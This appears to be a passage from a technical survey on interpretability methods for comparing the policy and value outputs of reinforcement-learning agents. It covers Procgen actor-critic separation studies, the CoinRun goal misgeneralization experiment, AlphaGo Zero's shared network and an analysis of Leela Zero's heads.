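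Crosscoders can make shared features look specific to one model, and model-specific features look shared. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) notes that training favours shared features, because a single one can reduce the error for both models. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) concluded that the standard training objective overestimates what two models share when their activations differ a lot. But *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) reports that many features crosscoders assign to one model correspond to shared concepts. The penalty on active features can cause this second error, so some researchers fix the average number of active features instead.

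Another problem is that each feature has only one strength for all the models together, so one can't tell which model made it active, as Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*. They compared a student model before and after it learned from a teacher. To get separate feature strengths for the two versions, they fed the old version into both of the student's inputs to the crosscoder, then did the same with the new version, and compared the results. They found that training neither added nor removed features, and that more than 98% of the frequently used features changed how often they were active by less than 20%.

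Nobody seems to have published a crosscoder for the actor and critic of a game-playing agent. The nearest work is *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which trained a sparse autoencoder on an agent's policy representation alone. Applying a crosscoder to an actor and a critic would probably be harder than comparing two versions of one language model, because the two networks usually start from different random weights and learn different tasks. Their activations may therefore differ a great deal, and the standard method exaggerates what two networks share when their activations differ that much. Yu and colleagues' remedy would not help, because it relies on the student's two versions having nearly the same activations, and an actor's activations would be meaningless as input to the critic's encoder.

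### Comparing heads on a shared trunk

Probes, CKA, mutual information and crosscoders can't separate the features behind two outputs that share a trunk. Because both outputs use the same activations, the tables X and Y are identical, and CKA is exactly 1 even if the policy head uses one half of the units and the value head uses the other half. Mutual information is also the same for both outputs, and a crosscoder has nothing to separate. Researchers instead have to find out how each head depends on the trunk.

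The heads' weights partly show which features can affect each output. In the version of Leela Chess Zero that Jenner and colleagues studied, the trunk produces 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares. The value head first reduces these to 32 numbers per square with a linear map, so at least 736 of the 768 dimensions have no effect on the value output. The policy head scores each move from only the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. A feature on any other square can't affect that score at this stage, although it can affect the value.

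For a head with a single layer of weights, one can compare the weights directly. Consider a trunk that ends in three units with activations h₁, h₂ and h₃. The policy head scores a certain move as h₁ + h₂, so its weights are (1, 1, 0). The value head computes h₂ + h₃, so its weights are (0, 1, 1). The cosine between the two lists of weights is

(1·0 + 1·1 + 0·1) / (√2 · √2) = 0.5

In a position where all three activations are 1, removing one unit at a time has these effects:

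| Unit removed | Policy score for the move | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| First | 1 | 2 |
| Second | 1 | 1 |
| Third | 2 | 1 |

The first unit affects only the policy, the third affects only the value and the second affects both. The cosine of 0.5 depends on the scale of the units, although it seems a fair summary. If the second unit's activations were ten times smaller and both heads gave it ten times the weight, the outputs would be the same in every position, and so would the effect of removing any unit. But the weights would be (1, 10, 0) and (0, 10, 1), with a cosine of 0.99. If the activations were instead ten times larger and the weights ten times smaller, the cosine would be 0.01.

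Correlated units cause a similar problem. Suppose the trunk contains two identical copies of the second unit, and the policy head uses one copy while the value head uses the other. The weights over the four units are (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), and the cosine is 0. The outputs are still the same, and removing both copies has the same effect as removing the original unit. Removing just one copy affects only one output, so someone who tested the units one at a time would wrongly conclude that the heads use different information.

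Correcting the cosine for the variance and correlation of the activations gives 0.5 in all of these versions if the three original activations vary independently and equally. But for heads like these, the corrected cosine is simply the correlation between the two outputs across positions, which one could calculate from the outputs alone.

### Patching and ablation with two outputs

Changing the activations and measuring both outputs avoids the problem of scale. Ablation replaces a component's activations with zeros or their average. Activation patching takes the replacements from another position, which makes it easier to target a particular piece of information.

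Jenner and colleagues make a small change to a chess position, such as adding a pawn, that makes the best move bad. They run the network on the altered position and save its activations. Then they run the network on the original position, but replace the activations of one component (for example, a single square at a single layer) with the saved ones and let the remaining layers run as normal. If the output changes a lot, that component carried information the output depended on. They choose alterations that greatly affect the network's preferred move but hardly affect the move probabilities of the weaker network they also used to select puzzles.

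Researchers can measure the effect of the same intervention on either output. For the policy, Jenner and colleagues measure the fall in the log odds of the correct move, log(p/(1 − p)), and for the value they use the log odds of a win. A fall of 1.5 lowers a probability from 50% to 18%. Equal falls in the two outputs don't show that a component is equally important to both, since a player who is a rook ahead may be winning with or without the correct move. A fairer comparison would divide each effect by the total change that the alteration causes in that output.

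Jenner and colleagues kept only alterations that reduced the best move's probability to less than 10%. They required no minimum change in the value, and only discarded alterations that made the position much better for the player to move. This suited their study, which was mainly about the policy. To compare the two outputs, one would also want alterations that clearly change the value, including some that leave the best move unchanged.

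Ablation can mislead because it can produce activations that don't occur in normal runs. If a unit's activation is always between 5 and 6, setting it to zero gives the later layers an input they were not trained on, and both outputs may change for that reason alone. Patching reduces this risk because the replacement comes from a real run of the network, although the mixture of activations from two runs can still be unusual.

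### The logit lens on each head

The logit lens applies the network's final output layers to the activations at an earlier depth. In a transformer, each layer adds its results to a running total, so the total after layer 8 has the same format as the total after layer 15, and the policy head can convert either into move probabilities. Applying the value head to the same activations would give a win probability. A researcher could then see whether the winning move and the prediction of a win appear at the same depth.

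The lens must be adjusted for Leela, whose layers normalise the running total after each addition. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) zeroed everything the later layers would add but kept their normalisation steps. They applied this lens only to the policy head. They played the intermediate policies against one another to check that they made sense, and the Elo rating rose from 351 at the input to 1,082 after layer 10 and 2,268 at the final output. A lens on the value head would need its own check, for instance whether its predictions of game results improve with depth.

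The heads were trained on the final layer's activations, so if an early layer stores the result of the game differently, the lens will give a poor prediction even though the information is there. This could affect the value head more than the policy head. Other researchers have trained extra layers to make the intermediate predictions more accurate. Sandmann and colleagues object that this training penalises disagreement between the intermediate and final answers, and they wanted to study that disagreement.

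### Why a network may not use what a probe finds

The three-unit trunk also shows how a probe can detect a fact that neither output uses. Suppose that whenever a rook stands on an open file, the first and third activations rise by 0.5 and the second falls by 0.5. The activations (1, 1, 1) become (1.5, 0.5, 1.5). A probe with weights (1, −1, 1) can easily detect such a rook because its total rises from 1 to 2.5. The policy score (1.5 + 0.5) and the value (0.5 + 1.5) both stay at 2.

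Removing any of these units would still change at least one output, because the heads use them for other things. So an accurate probe and a large ablation effect, even together, do not show that the network uses the fact. Testing this requires changing the encoded fact itself, here by moving the activations along the direction (1, −1, 1), and checking whether the outputs change.

Unused information is probably common, since a large trunk has room for it and some facts may be left over from earlier steps of the computation. Even a fact that the network uses may not determine its output. Sandmann and colleagues found chess puzzles in which the correct solution was decodable and influenced the policy output, but later layers overrode it.

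### Controls

A probe may succeed even on an untrained network, because random weights still pass on much of the information in the input. Researchers can measure this effect by training the same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random weights. Jenner and colleagues used a probe to find where a piece lands two moves later. It was right 92% of the time on the trained network and 15% on a random one, so most of its accuracy must come from what the network learned.

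The random-network control also helps when comparing two sets of positions. Sandmann and colleagues report that their probe reached 79% on puzzles with overridden solutions and 90% on solved puzzles, but probes on random networks also did worse on the overridden ones. So at least part of the gap may come from the puzzles rather than from what the network had learned. Comparing an actor with a critic would require an untrained copy of each, particularly if their architectures differ.

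Interventions need a comparison with random changes. When Sandmann and colleagues pushed activations in a direction related to a chess concept, such as king safety, they repeated the procedure with 50 random directions. They also chose the strength of each push on half of the puzzles and measured its effect on the other half. Without this split, reporting the best of many strengths would make even a useless direction look helpful. Yu and colleagues used a similar control on language models. When they applied the changes they had measured to shuffled features, accuracy no longer improved. With two outputs, the random changes should be scored on both, since one output may be more sensitive to any disturbance.

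Differences in size also complicate comparisons between a shared network and two separate ones. On 9×9 Go, *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a version with separate networks for policy and action values that needed twice the computation of the shared design. If such a version plays better, the extra computation could be the reason. Garcin and colleagues varied the number of parameters and found that separate networks still outperformed a shared network with four times as many, so extra capacity is unlikely to explain the better scores. Comparisons of features also need matching layer widths, because a wider layer gives a probe more dimensions to use, inflates CKA on small samples and makes nearest-neighbour estimates less reliable.

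## Separate policy and value networks in procedurally generated video games

Most comparisons of separate and shared networks for policy and value use Procgen, a benchmark of 16 video games whose levels are generated by a program. Levels of the same game differ in layout, background and enemies but have the same goal. In the usual test, an agent trains on 200 levels and then plays new ones. It chooses each action from the current screen without a search program, so any planning has to happen inside its network.

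### Why researchers separated the two networks

Agents for these games usually learn by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an actor-critic algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. PPO collects a batch of gameplay, trains on it for a few passes (epochs) and then discards it. In the standard version, the actor and critic are heads on a shared trunk.

In *Phasic Policy Gradient*, Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020) identified two problems with sharing one network between the policy and the value function. An update that reduces the value error can make the policy worse, however carefully the designers weight the two errors. The policy and the value function also tolerate different amounts of repeated training on the same data. In phasic policy gradient (PPG), which moves part of the value training to a separate phase, one epoch per batch was almost always best or nearly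 best for the policy, while additional value training kept helping up to about six epochs. Ordinary PPO did best with three epochs for both. They concluded that the extra epochs had helped PPO only because they improved its value function.

Simply splitting the network did not work when Cobbe and colleagues trained a version of PPO whose actor and critic shared no parameters. Raileanu and Fergus describe its performance as drastically worse, with no sign of progress on many of the games. They suggest that the actor's training signal alone is too sparse and noisy to produce good visual features, whereas the value error gives a denser and steadier signal. *DNA* (2022), which presents another two-network algorithm, cites this difference in noise as a reason for separating the networks.

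PPG therefore also trains the actor's network to predict values, but only once every 32 policy updates. A single-trunk version on the same schedule did almost as well as the two-network version. This suggests that most of the benefit came from controlling when the value error could change the actor's features, and little from giving the two outputs different features.

Raileanu and Fergus instead proposed overfitting as the explanation. Their two Ninja levels showed that a critic may need to recognise a level to predict its value, even when the right action is the same in both. In one Ninja level, they found that the value estimates of a PPO agent trained on 200 levels rose almost linearly with time. The true value also rises as the exit gets closer, but the screen doesn't show how far away the exit is, so the agent had probably memorised the level's length. An agent trained on 10,000 levels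 showed no such trend.

They also trained PPO agents on between 200 and 10,000 levels. Agents trained on more levels scored higher on unseen levels and had larger value errors. This fits the overfitting explanation but is weak evidence for it, because more levels would make values harder to memorise and policies more general even if the two outputs were unrelated.

The ablations of DAAC are more convincing. DAAC uses separate policy and value networks, and its policy network also learns to predict the advantage of each action, which gives it useful features without training on the value error. When the policy network was trained to predict value instead, scores on unseen levels fell. Adding an advantage head to an ordinary shared network did not match DAAC either. In the four games used for this comparison, training the policy network's features on value seemed to harm generalisation.

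A further version, IDAAC, tries to remove information about time from the actor's features. A small extra network learns to tell which of two frames came earlier in an episode, and the actor's network learns features that make this impossible. With PPO's score set to 100, the averages over all 16 games were:

| Algorithm | Training levels | Unseen levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |
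| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

PPG performed better on the levels it had trained on and worse on new ones, which would be expected if value training gives the actor some level-specific features. IDAAC's extra network improved performance very little on Procgen.

### Sharing only the early layers

Two full networks take a lot of compute, so in *Analyzing the Sensitivity to Policy-Value Decoupling in Deep Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2024), Nafi, Ali and Hsu tried designs in which the actor and critic share only some layers. Their base network has 15 convolutional layers in three blocks of five. The actor and critic share the first ten layers in one design ("late separation") and only the first five in another ("early separation"). The researchers compared both designs with a fully shared network and with two separate networks.

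Late separation had the best interquartile mean (the average after discarding the top and bottom quarters of the runs) across the 16 games, but full separation had a slightly higher ordinary mean. Early separation did worse than late separation, although it gives each output more layers of its own. Nafi and colleagues suggest that the first layers detect edges and object parts, which both outputs can use, and that an actor with too many layers of its own benefits too little from the value error.

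The full-separation design also had an advantage head and updated the two networks in separate phases, because plain separation fails. Since it differed from the other designs in more than the number of shared layers, the comparison can't show exactly how much sharing is best.

The exception was the game Plunder, where only full separation succeeded. Plunder shows the remaining time as a bar at the top of the screen. When Nafi and colleagues mapped which pixels most affected the policy, the partly shared network responded to the whole bar, while the fully separate actor responded mainly to a mark at its end. They attribute the partly shared network's failure to value features influencing the policy. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from one game and maps of a few frames.

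### What separate actors and critics encode

These studies inferred from scores what the two networks had learned. Garcin and colleagues measured it. They trained PPO, PPG and a variant of PPG on all 16 games, each with a shared trunk and with separate networks. The variant, delayed-critic policy gradient (DCPG), comes from *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and trains the critic on delayed value targets. After training, they used the nearest-neighbour method to estimate four kinds of mutual information in each representation. The changes for PPO, relative to the shared trunk, were:

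| Information in the representation | What it would allow | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level identity | Recognising which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| Value | Predicting the return from this point | +37% | +41% |
| Action between two observations | Working out which action led from one observation to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Link between successive observations | Telling a real pair of successive observations from a mismatched pair | −96% | +324% |

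The assembly-line example, in which levels differ in the kinds, number and order of parts, explains most of this pattern. The smallest representation sufficient for a perfect actor has two states, one for "accept" and one for "reject", so the state fully determines the action. But if defects occur at random, knowing whether one part is defective doesn't help predict whether the next one is, so successive states are independent.

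A perfect critic only has to count the remaining parts. If five are left now, four will be left next, so the count in one state predicts the count in the next. The count drops by one whether the agent accepts or rejects the part, so it carries no information about which action the agent took. It does help identify the level, since only a long level ever has ten parts left. An actor that used such information might learn that three objects on the line mean level 1, and that it should reject the triangle in level 1. This rule would work in training but fail on a new level.

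Garcin and colleagues conclude that a shared network generally cannot have the optimal representation for both tasks. This follows from their definition of optimal, which also requires a representation to be as small as possible. The measurements matter more here than the theorem, because they show that networks specialise even when nothing forces them to compress.

The shared and separate versions of PPO also differed in their training schedules. According to the training settings, the shared version made three epochs over each batch for both tasks, while the separate version made one for the actor and nine for the critic. Some of the differences in the table could therefore come from the amount of training. The schedule might also help explain why separate networks beat a shared one with four times as many parameters. It might also help explain why Garcin and colleagues' separate PPO worked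 without an advantage head, and scored about the same with one, when the earlier attempt at plain separation had failed.

### A limit on overfitting

To connect level identity with generalisation, Garcin and colleagues adapt a theorem by Bertrán and colleagues from 2020. The gap between the average return on the training levels and on all levels is at most

√(2D² · I / n)

where n is the number of training levels, I is the mutual information between the actor's representation and the level, and D is at least twice the largest value any position can have. Suppose a game pays 10 for reaching the exit, so D is 20, and the agent trains on 200 equally common levels. If the actor's representation always identifies the level, I is the natural logarithm of 200, or 5.3, and the gap is at most 4.6. Reducing I by a fifth, as separation did for PPO, lowers the limit only to 4.1. Training on 10,000 levels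 lowers it to 0.9, even if the representation still identifies every one.

According to the formula, the gap would be zero if the actor's representation contained no information about the level. The gap can also be zero when the representation does contain such information, because an actor can encode the level without relying on it. Garcin and colleagues nevertheless treat a high I as a sign of overfitting, although their own figures for PPG and DCPG are evidence against this. The next table gives the percentage of the available information about the level that each representation kept.

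| Algorithm | Shared trunk | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 65 | 52 | 88 |
| PPG | 70 | 76 | 82 |
| DCPG | 78 | 76 | 82 |

Separating the actor and critic networks substantially reduced the actor's information about the level only in PPO. In PPG, separation increased that information, but PPG and DCPG both outperformed PPO. PPG and DCPG also train the actor's network on values, which leaves a much smaller difference between actor and critic.

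Garcin and colleagues explain the good scores by dividing value information into a part that holds in any level, such as the fact that a nearby enemy lowers the expected return, and a part that depends on knowing which level it is. PPG does its auxiliary value training on batches 32 times larger than PPO's, so each batch covers more varied situations. In their experiments, larger auxiliary batches raised both the scores and the actor's value information. The increase in level information came mainly from the additional updates. They infer that the actor benefits from the value information that holds in every level, although they did not measure it separately.

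Other training tasks for the actor gave mixed support to this view. Randomly altering the images, which makes the data more varied, improved scores for all three algorithms. Training the actor to predict what follows each action helped PPG and DCPG but not PPO. MICo, which arranges the representation so that distances reflect differences in value, usually lowered scores. In PPO, it raised the share of level information in the actor from 52% to 85%.

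### Value information in an actor without value training

In the table for PPO, the separate actor surprisingly had 37% more value information than the shared trunk, even though the value error directly changes the shared trunk but not the separate actor. The critic affects the separate actor only through the advantage estimate in the actor's updates, which depends on the critic's predictions.

This connection could increase the value information in the actor in two ways. The critic's estimates might train the actor to extract value from the screen. Or they might change how the agent plays, so that it reaches situations where the screen contains more information about value. The actor's representation would then contain more value information simply because its input did.

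Garcin and colleagues tested this by dividing the value information in the representation by the value information in the observations. The shared trunk kept 89.3% of the available information and the separate actor kept 90.1%, with standard errors of 2 and 4 points. The observations contained more value information after separation, so the increase in the actor's representation came from the data it collected, not from a noticeably better ability to extract value.

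A better agent might also collect such data without any special influence from the critic, because its returns become easier to predict from the screen if it dies less often by accident. But applying MICo to the critic alone also increased the value information in the observations while making the agent's scores worse, so better play can't explain that increase. Training the critic to predict the effects of actions likewise made the observations more informative about which action the agent had taken. Information about the level hardly changed, as expected, because the agent can't choose its level.

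The test is less able to rule out that training teaches the actor a little about value. Both ratios are close to the maximum of 100%, and the standard errors are too large to detect a difference of a few percentage points. The test also applies only to PPO, because PPG and DCPG deliberately train the actor to predict value.

### Information about dynamics is not planning

The critic's 324% increase in mutual information between its representations of successive observations may not mean that it learned how the game unfolds, which a planner would need to know. Features unrelated to movement can also raise this measure. Suppose a critic encoded only the background, and each of 200 equally common levels had a different one. Successive representations would always match, and their mutual information would be log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, even though the critic encoded nothing about how the game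 unfolds. PPO's separate critic did encode more about the level, so this effect probably accounts for part of the increase. Measuring the mutual information within each level would remove the effect of fixed backgrounds.

The value of a position also changes gradually as the agent approaches a reward. A critic that encodes value accurately will therefore have linked representations at successive steps, even if it computes value from the current screen alone. For example, the count of remaining parts on the assembly line perfectly predicts the next count, but keeping that count requires no planning.

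To choose between actions, a planner also needs information about how their consequences differ. PPO's critic became worse in this respect, because its successive representations contained less information about the action that connected them. Garcin and colleagues proved that a representation has the Markov property if it keeps all the information about both the action and the link, which means that the current representation and the action are enough to predict the next representation. Such a representation would suit a planner that simulated the game inside it. Neither the actor nor the critic came close to keeping all of both kinds of information, and the sum of the two kinds did not correlate significantly with the agents' scores.

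A separate critic is not used to choose actions after training, so deleting it then would not change how the agent plays. Whatever the critic encodes about the future can affect play only through the training updates it influenced.

The actor could still be planning despite losing 96% of the link, because Garcin and colleagues measured the representation just before the output. An actor could look several steps ahead in its earlier layers and pass on only the selected action, and its final representation would then resemble that of the simple accept-or-reject actor. Testing this would require probing the earlier layers for future actions and intervening on whatever the probes found. The study did neither because it was about specialisation, not planning.

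### How value training and policy training generalise

Critics may encode level-specific details partly because of how they learn. In temporal-difference learning, the target for a position's value is the next reward plus the network's own estimate for the next position. Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this method makes a network learn abrupt differences between positions before it learns broad trends.

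Their analysis starts with a table that stores a separate value for each position. They split the error in the table into components, each with a number λ between −1 and 1. A component with λ near 1 changes little from one position to the next, while one with λ near −1 switches sign at almost every step. After training for a time t, the remaining fraction of each component is

exp(−t(1 − γλ))

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the error shrinks at a rate of 0.01 for λ = 1 and 1.99 for λ = −1, so the abrupt component disappears about 200 times faster. If the targets were complete returns from finished games, all components would shrink at the same rate.

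Neural networks normally learn smooth patterns first, which partly explains why they generalise. Lyle and colleagues expected temporal-difference learning to counteract this tendency and push a network towards treating each position separately. They tested this by measuring how much an update for one position changed the predictions for others. In games with frequent rewards, these changes were smaller in networks trained by temporal differences than in untrained networks with random weights. In networks trained directly on the policy, an update for one position had a large effect on the policy in other positions. Training a network to copy a finished agent's policy, which avoids temporal differences, improved play on new Procgen levels.

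This agrees with Garcin and colleagues' finding that critics encode more about individual levels than actors do. But the main comparison was between agents that learn action values and agents that learn policies, rather than the actor and critic of one agent. The explanation also can't cover every critic. Raileanu and Fergus define their critic's target as the complete discounted return, for which Lyle and colleagues' formula predicts no preference for abrupt differences. Yet that critic's estimates still followed the number of steps left in a level. The simpler explanation, that values differ between levels, seems sufficient in that case.

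### The moved coin in CoinRun

An experiment on the Procgen game CoinRun shows directly what an actor and a critic respond to when cues that occurred together in training are separated. Information measures can't show this. The agent starts at the left of a level and earns its reward by reaching a coin at the far right, next to the end wall. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a PPO agent on 100,000 such levels and then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

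In training, going to the coin and going to the end of the level had always earned the same reward, so the agent had no way to learn which one mattered. The failure became rarer when Koch and colleagues moved the coin in up to 11% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports the same behaviour in a replication, and finds that placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each training level was enough to make an agent collect it wherever it appeared in a level.

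The agent's behaviour doesn't show whether its value output had the same flaw. The critic might have learned to value the coin while the actor learned only to run right. Earlier work gave some reason to expect this. In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Jacob Hilton and colleagues studied a CoinRun agent using attribution, which estimates how much each feature or part of the image contributes to an output. They found a feature that detected coins and raised the predicted value.

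In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, a blog post on the CoinRun experiment, jbkjr (Jack Koch) and Langosco (2021) applied these tools to levels where the coin had been moved. The coin generally no longer received positive attribution, and no single feature detected it regardless of its surroundings. They called these results somewhat inconclusive. They also plotted the value estimate through one episode, and it rose far more when the end wall came into view than in response to the coin.

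Hilton agreed in a comment that the agent was best described as heading for the end of the level, but raised several objections to the attribution analysis:

- The game has two versions with slightly different graphics. The agent had trained on one, and the levels with moved coins came from the other, so the images were less familiar than the researchers had assumed.
- They had used the altered levels both to select the most important features and to measure their effect on value. The coin feature might still have raised the value, but too weakly for the method to select it.
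- A weaker effect could mean that the early layers no longer detected the coin, or that the later layers gave the detection less weight. The analysis did not separate these possibilities.
- The method illustrates each feature with the images that activate it most. A feature that responds only slightly to coins could therefore appear to be about coins.

A 2022 revision of Koch and colleagues' paper, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoids most of these problems by examining the value output directly. Koch and colleagues compared its average over 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The value was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The revision also includes attribution maps, in which the end wall mattered at least as much as the coin. But Koch and colleagues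 say that, judging by the maps alone, the coin might still have some importance.

The critic had also learned the wrong goal, but a slightly different one from the actor's. Koch and colleagues conclude that the critic had come to favour being at the end wall, while the actor had simply come to favour moving right. They had changed the wall so that the agent could pass through it. In a typical episode, the value estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin had been during training. An agent that preferred positions with high value estimates would have stopped there or come back, but this one kept moving right and passed through the wall all 114 times it reached it.

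The wall test is evidence against the agent planning by comparing the critic's values for the positions its actions would lead to. The agent could still be planning toward a different goal, such as getting as far right as possible, but a habit of moving right and jumping over obstacles would explain the behaviour more simply. The disagreement between the actor and the critic is not very surprising. The agent could never get past the wall during training, so neither output had learned anything about the other side. PPO also does not require the actor to move toward positions to which the critic assigns high values.

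The actor and critic in this experiment were heads on a shared convolutional trunk. Two outputs can therefore respond to different cues, and contradict each other in an unfamiliar situation, even when they share nearly all their layers.

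## One shared network for both outputs in Go

In Procgen, agents often play new levels better when the actor and critic have separate networks. Experiments in Go mostly favour a shared trunk.

### AlphaGo Zero with one network or two

When DeepMind replaced AlphaGo's two networks with one, it also changed the type of layer. To measure the two changes separately, Silver and colleagues trained four networks:

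| Name | Trunk | Policy and value outputs |
|---|---|---|
| sep-conv (as in AlphaGo Lee) | 12 convolutional blocks | A trunk each |
| dual-conv | 12 convolutional blocks | Shared trunk |
| sep-res | 20 residual blocks | A trunk each |
| dual-res (as in AlphaGo Zero) | 20 residual blocks | Shared trunk |

A residual block adds its result to its input instead of replacing the input. All four networks learned from the same 2 million games, which an earlier run of AlphaGo Zero had played against itself, so no network could influence its own training data.

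DeepMind then combined each network with AlphaGo Zero's search program and had the players compete at five seconds per move. Sharing the trunk added about 600 Elo points, roughly as much as switching to residual blocks. The shared networks also predicted the winners of professional games with less error, but predicted the professionals' moves slightly less accurately.

Lower accuracy on human moves doesn't necessarily mean a worse policy. A network that DeepMind trained on human games predicted 54.3% of professional moves, while AlphaGo Zero's network predicted 49.0% after three days of self-play, yet AlphaGo Zero was a much stronger player. The comparison therefore shows that AlphaGo Zero's value output was better, but it doesn't show whether its policy output was weaker.

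Silver and colleagues give two reasons for the gain in strength, one of which is speed. The search needs a policy and a value for every new position, so with two networks it can examine only about half as many positions in five seconds. *ELF OpenGo* (2019), which describes Facebook's open reimplementation of AlphaZero for Go, reports that doubling the number of simulations added about 200 Elo even for its final network. If AlphaGo Zero gained a similar amount, speed would explain about a third of the 600 points. This estimate is rough because the benefit of doubling varies with the program and the time limit.

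The other reason, which Silver and colleagues consider more important, is that training on both tasks pushes the network towards a shared representation that is useful for several purposes. This probably helps the value output most, because a large network can memorise the result of each game instead of learning to evaluate positions. AlphaGo's earlier value network had an error of 0.19 on the human games it trained on and 0.37 on new ones, while a combined network had errors of 0.177 and 0.185.

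Sharing may not account for all of that improvement. The combined network was also deeper and had residual blocks, and DeepMind gave its value error only a hundredth of the usual weight. The policy error therefore dominated how the trunk was trained, and the value head received mostly features that help predict moves. Such features are less likely to identify a particular game.

### Three designs on a smaller board

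*Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* compares designs for an agent that learns 9×9 Go without a search program. The agent's value output gives an action value for each move. The table shows its win rate against a fixed opponent by the amount of training, in millions of simulated moves.

| Design | 200 | 400 | 600 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
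| One trunk, one head for both outputs | 3% | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| One trunk, two heads | 53% | 80% | 85% | 89% |
| Two separate networks | 61% | 85% | 87% | 89% |

With the same amount of play, the separate networks learned faster, and the shared trunk caught up only at the end. But running two networks takes about twice as much computation, and at equal computation the shared trunk led 80% to 61% at first and 89% to 85% later.

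This result supports sharing less strongly than DeepMind's does. On 9×9 Go the shared trunk saved computation, but there is no sign that it improved either output. One possible reason is that this agent's value output learned from a blend of the final result and the agent's own later estimates, which is less noisy than the final result alone, so sharing had less to improve. The networks also had only six residual blocks, so a second trunk added capacity that a 20-block network may not need.

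The failure of the single head is more surprising, because in this algorithm the trained policy should depend only on the action values. According to a theorem in the same work, training should converge to a policy in which each move's probability is proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the move's action value and α is a constant, here 0.03.

Suppose two moves have action values of 0.5 and 0.4. The formula makes the better move 28 times as probable as the other, so the policy plays it about 97% of the time. If the policy used the action values directly as its scores, without dividing by α, it would play the better move only 52% of the time. A head that produced one set of numbers for both purposes would therefore get at least one of them badly wrong. Dividing by α would fix this once training had converged, but until then the policy lags behind the action values by design, to keep the agent's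 play from changing too abruptly. The researchers say only that a single head can be too restrictive, so the mismatch of scale is a guess at the cause.

### Why Go differs from Procgen

The screen in Procgen doesn't show how long a level is, so the critic often has to recognise the level. In Go, the board, the recent moves and the compensation that White receives for moving second contain everything relevant to the result. AlphaGo Zero also kept generating new games, whereas the Procgen agents trained repeatedly on the same 200 levels. Value training in Go is therefore less likely to teach the trunk features that are useless for choosing moves. However, a value network trained on a fixed set of human games did memorise them.

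In Procgen, the value output may have the better training signal, as Raileanu and Fergus suggested, but in AlphaGo Zero the policy output does, because the value output gets only one noisy result per game. A shared trunk lets the value output use features that are hard to learn from so few results. This fits DeepMind's finding that sharing clearly improved the value predictions but slightly reduced move accuracy.

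Wu (2020) explains in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* that policy and value training still conflict in Go, but over data. The value output learns best from many games, even if the program chooses most moves quickly. The policy output needs long searches, because a short search seldom improves on the policy's own suggestions. Wu's program KataGo makes a long search on a quarter of its turns, plays the rest quickly, and trains only on the positions with long searches. A version that used the same search length on every turn took about 1.37 times as long to reach the same strength. Separate networks would face this conflict too, since it concerns how to spend computing time on self-play.

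A second network adds more computation in Go than in Procgen, because a Go program with a tree search runs both networks on every position it examines, while a Procgen agent doesn't need its critic after training.

### How Leela Zero's heads use the trunk

We can't tell from playing strength what information the two heads use from a shared trunk. In 2023 Haoxing Du, then an intern at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examined this in Leela Zero, an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero (and a different program from Leela Chess Zero). Du switched off the search and studied the network alone.

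The largest version of Leela Zero has 40 residual blocks and 256 channels. A channel is a 19×19 grid of activations, with one number for each point on the board. Because each block adds to the existing activations, information about a point mostly stays at that point, and a channel tends to keep its meaning from block to block. When Du used the logit lens with the policy head on two example positions, the strongest moves stood out by layer 10. Over 50 positions, though, the full output didn't come close to the final policy until after layer 30.

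The policy head is simple enough to understand from its weights. It first reduces the channels to two grids, each of which looks like a map of the good moves. The next layer does little more than add the two maps together. Channel 166, which by itself resembles the policy output, makes the largest positive contribution to one map. Even at the first layer, this channel is active only on empty points. Channels that mark illegal moves contribute negatively.

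A Go player may also pass, which has no corresponding point on the board. The second map, to which channel 24 contributes most, is shifted down by one row. This leaves the top row free, and the policy head calculates the score for passing mainly from that row. Du suggests that edges are convenient for information about the whole board because players use them less.

Du also found a small flaw in the weights and used it to test this interpretation. The score for passing depends slightly on the unshifted map too, especially on its third row from the bottom. Good moves in that row should therefore make a pass more probable, although they have nothing to do with passing. Du took an artificial position with its good moves in that row and rotated it to make three others that are equivalent under the rules. The policy looked essentially the same in all four, but a pass was two to three times as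 probable in the original as in the rotated versions.

The value head reduces the channels to a single grid, from which it calculates 256 intermediate features. Of these, 6 raise the predicted result, 49 lower it and the other 201 have almost no effect. The features that raise it use alternate points, like the white squares of a checkerboard, and those that lower it use the points in between.

Let xᵢ be the list of 256 activations at point i. Leaving out the intermediate features and some smaller steps, the two heads compute roughly

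score of a move at point i ≈ a · xᵢ + b · xⱼ

value ≈ tanh( Σᵢ sᵢ (c · xᵢ) )

where j is the point just below i, and a, b and c are lists of 256 weights. The sign sᵢ is +1 on one checkerboard and −1 on the other, and tanh keeps the value between −1 and 1. At each point, then, the policy head uses two directions in the 256-dimensional space of activations and the value head uses one. A change in xᵢ that is perpendicular to all three has no effect on either output.

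The alternating signs matter as much as the directions. If a channel marked good moves and the value head gave it some weight, a good move on one checkerboard would raise the value, while an equally good move on the other would lower it. These effects would largely cancel over a whole board, so the value head can't make much direct use of a map of good moves. The trunk has to supply information about the result in a different pattern.

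It is unclear why that pattern is a checkerboard. Image networks often produce checkerboards because some of their layers skip points, but Leela Zero has no such layers.

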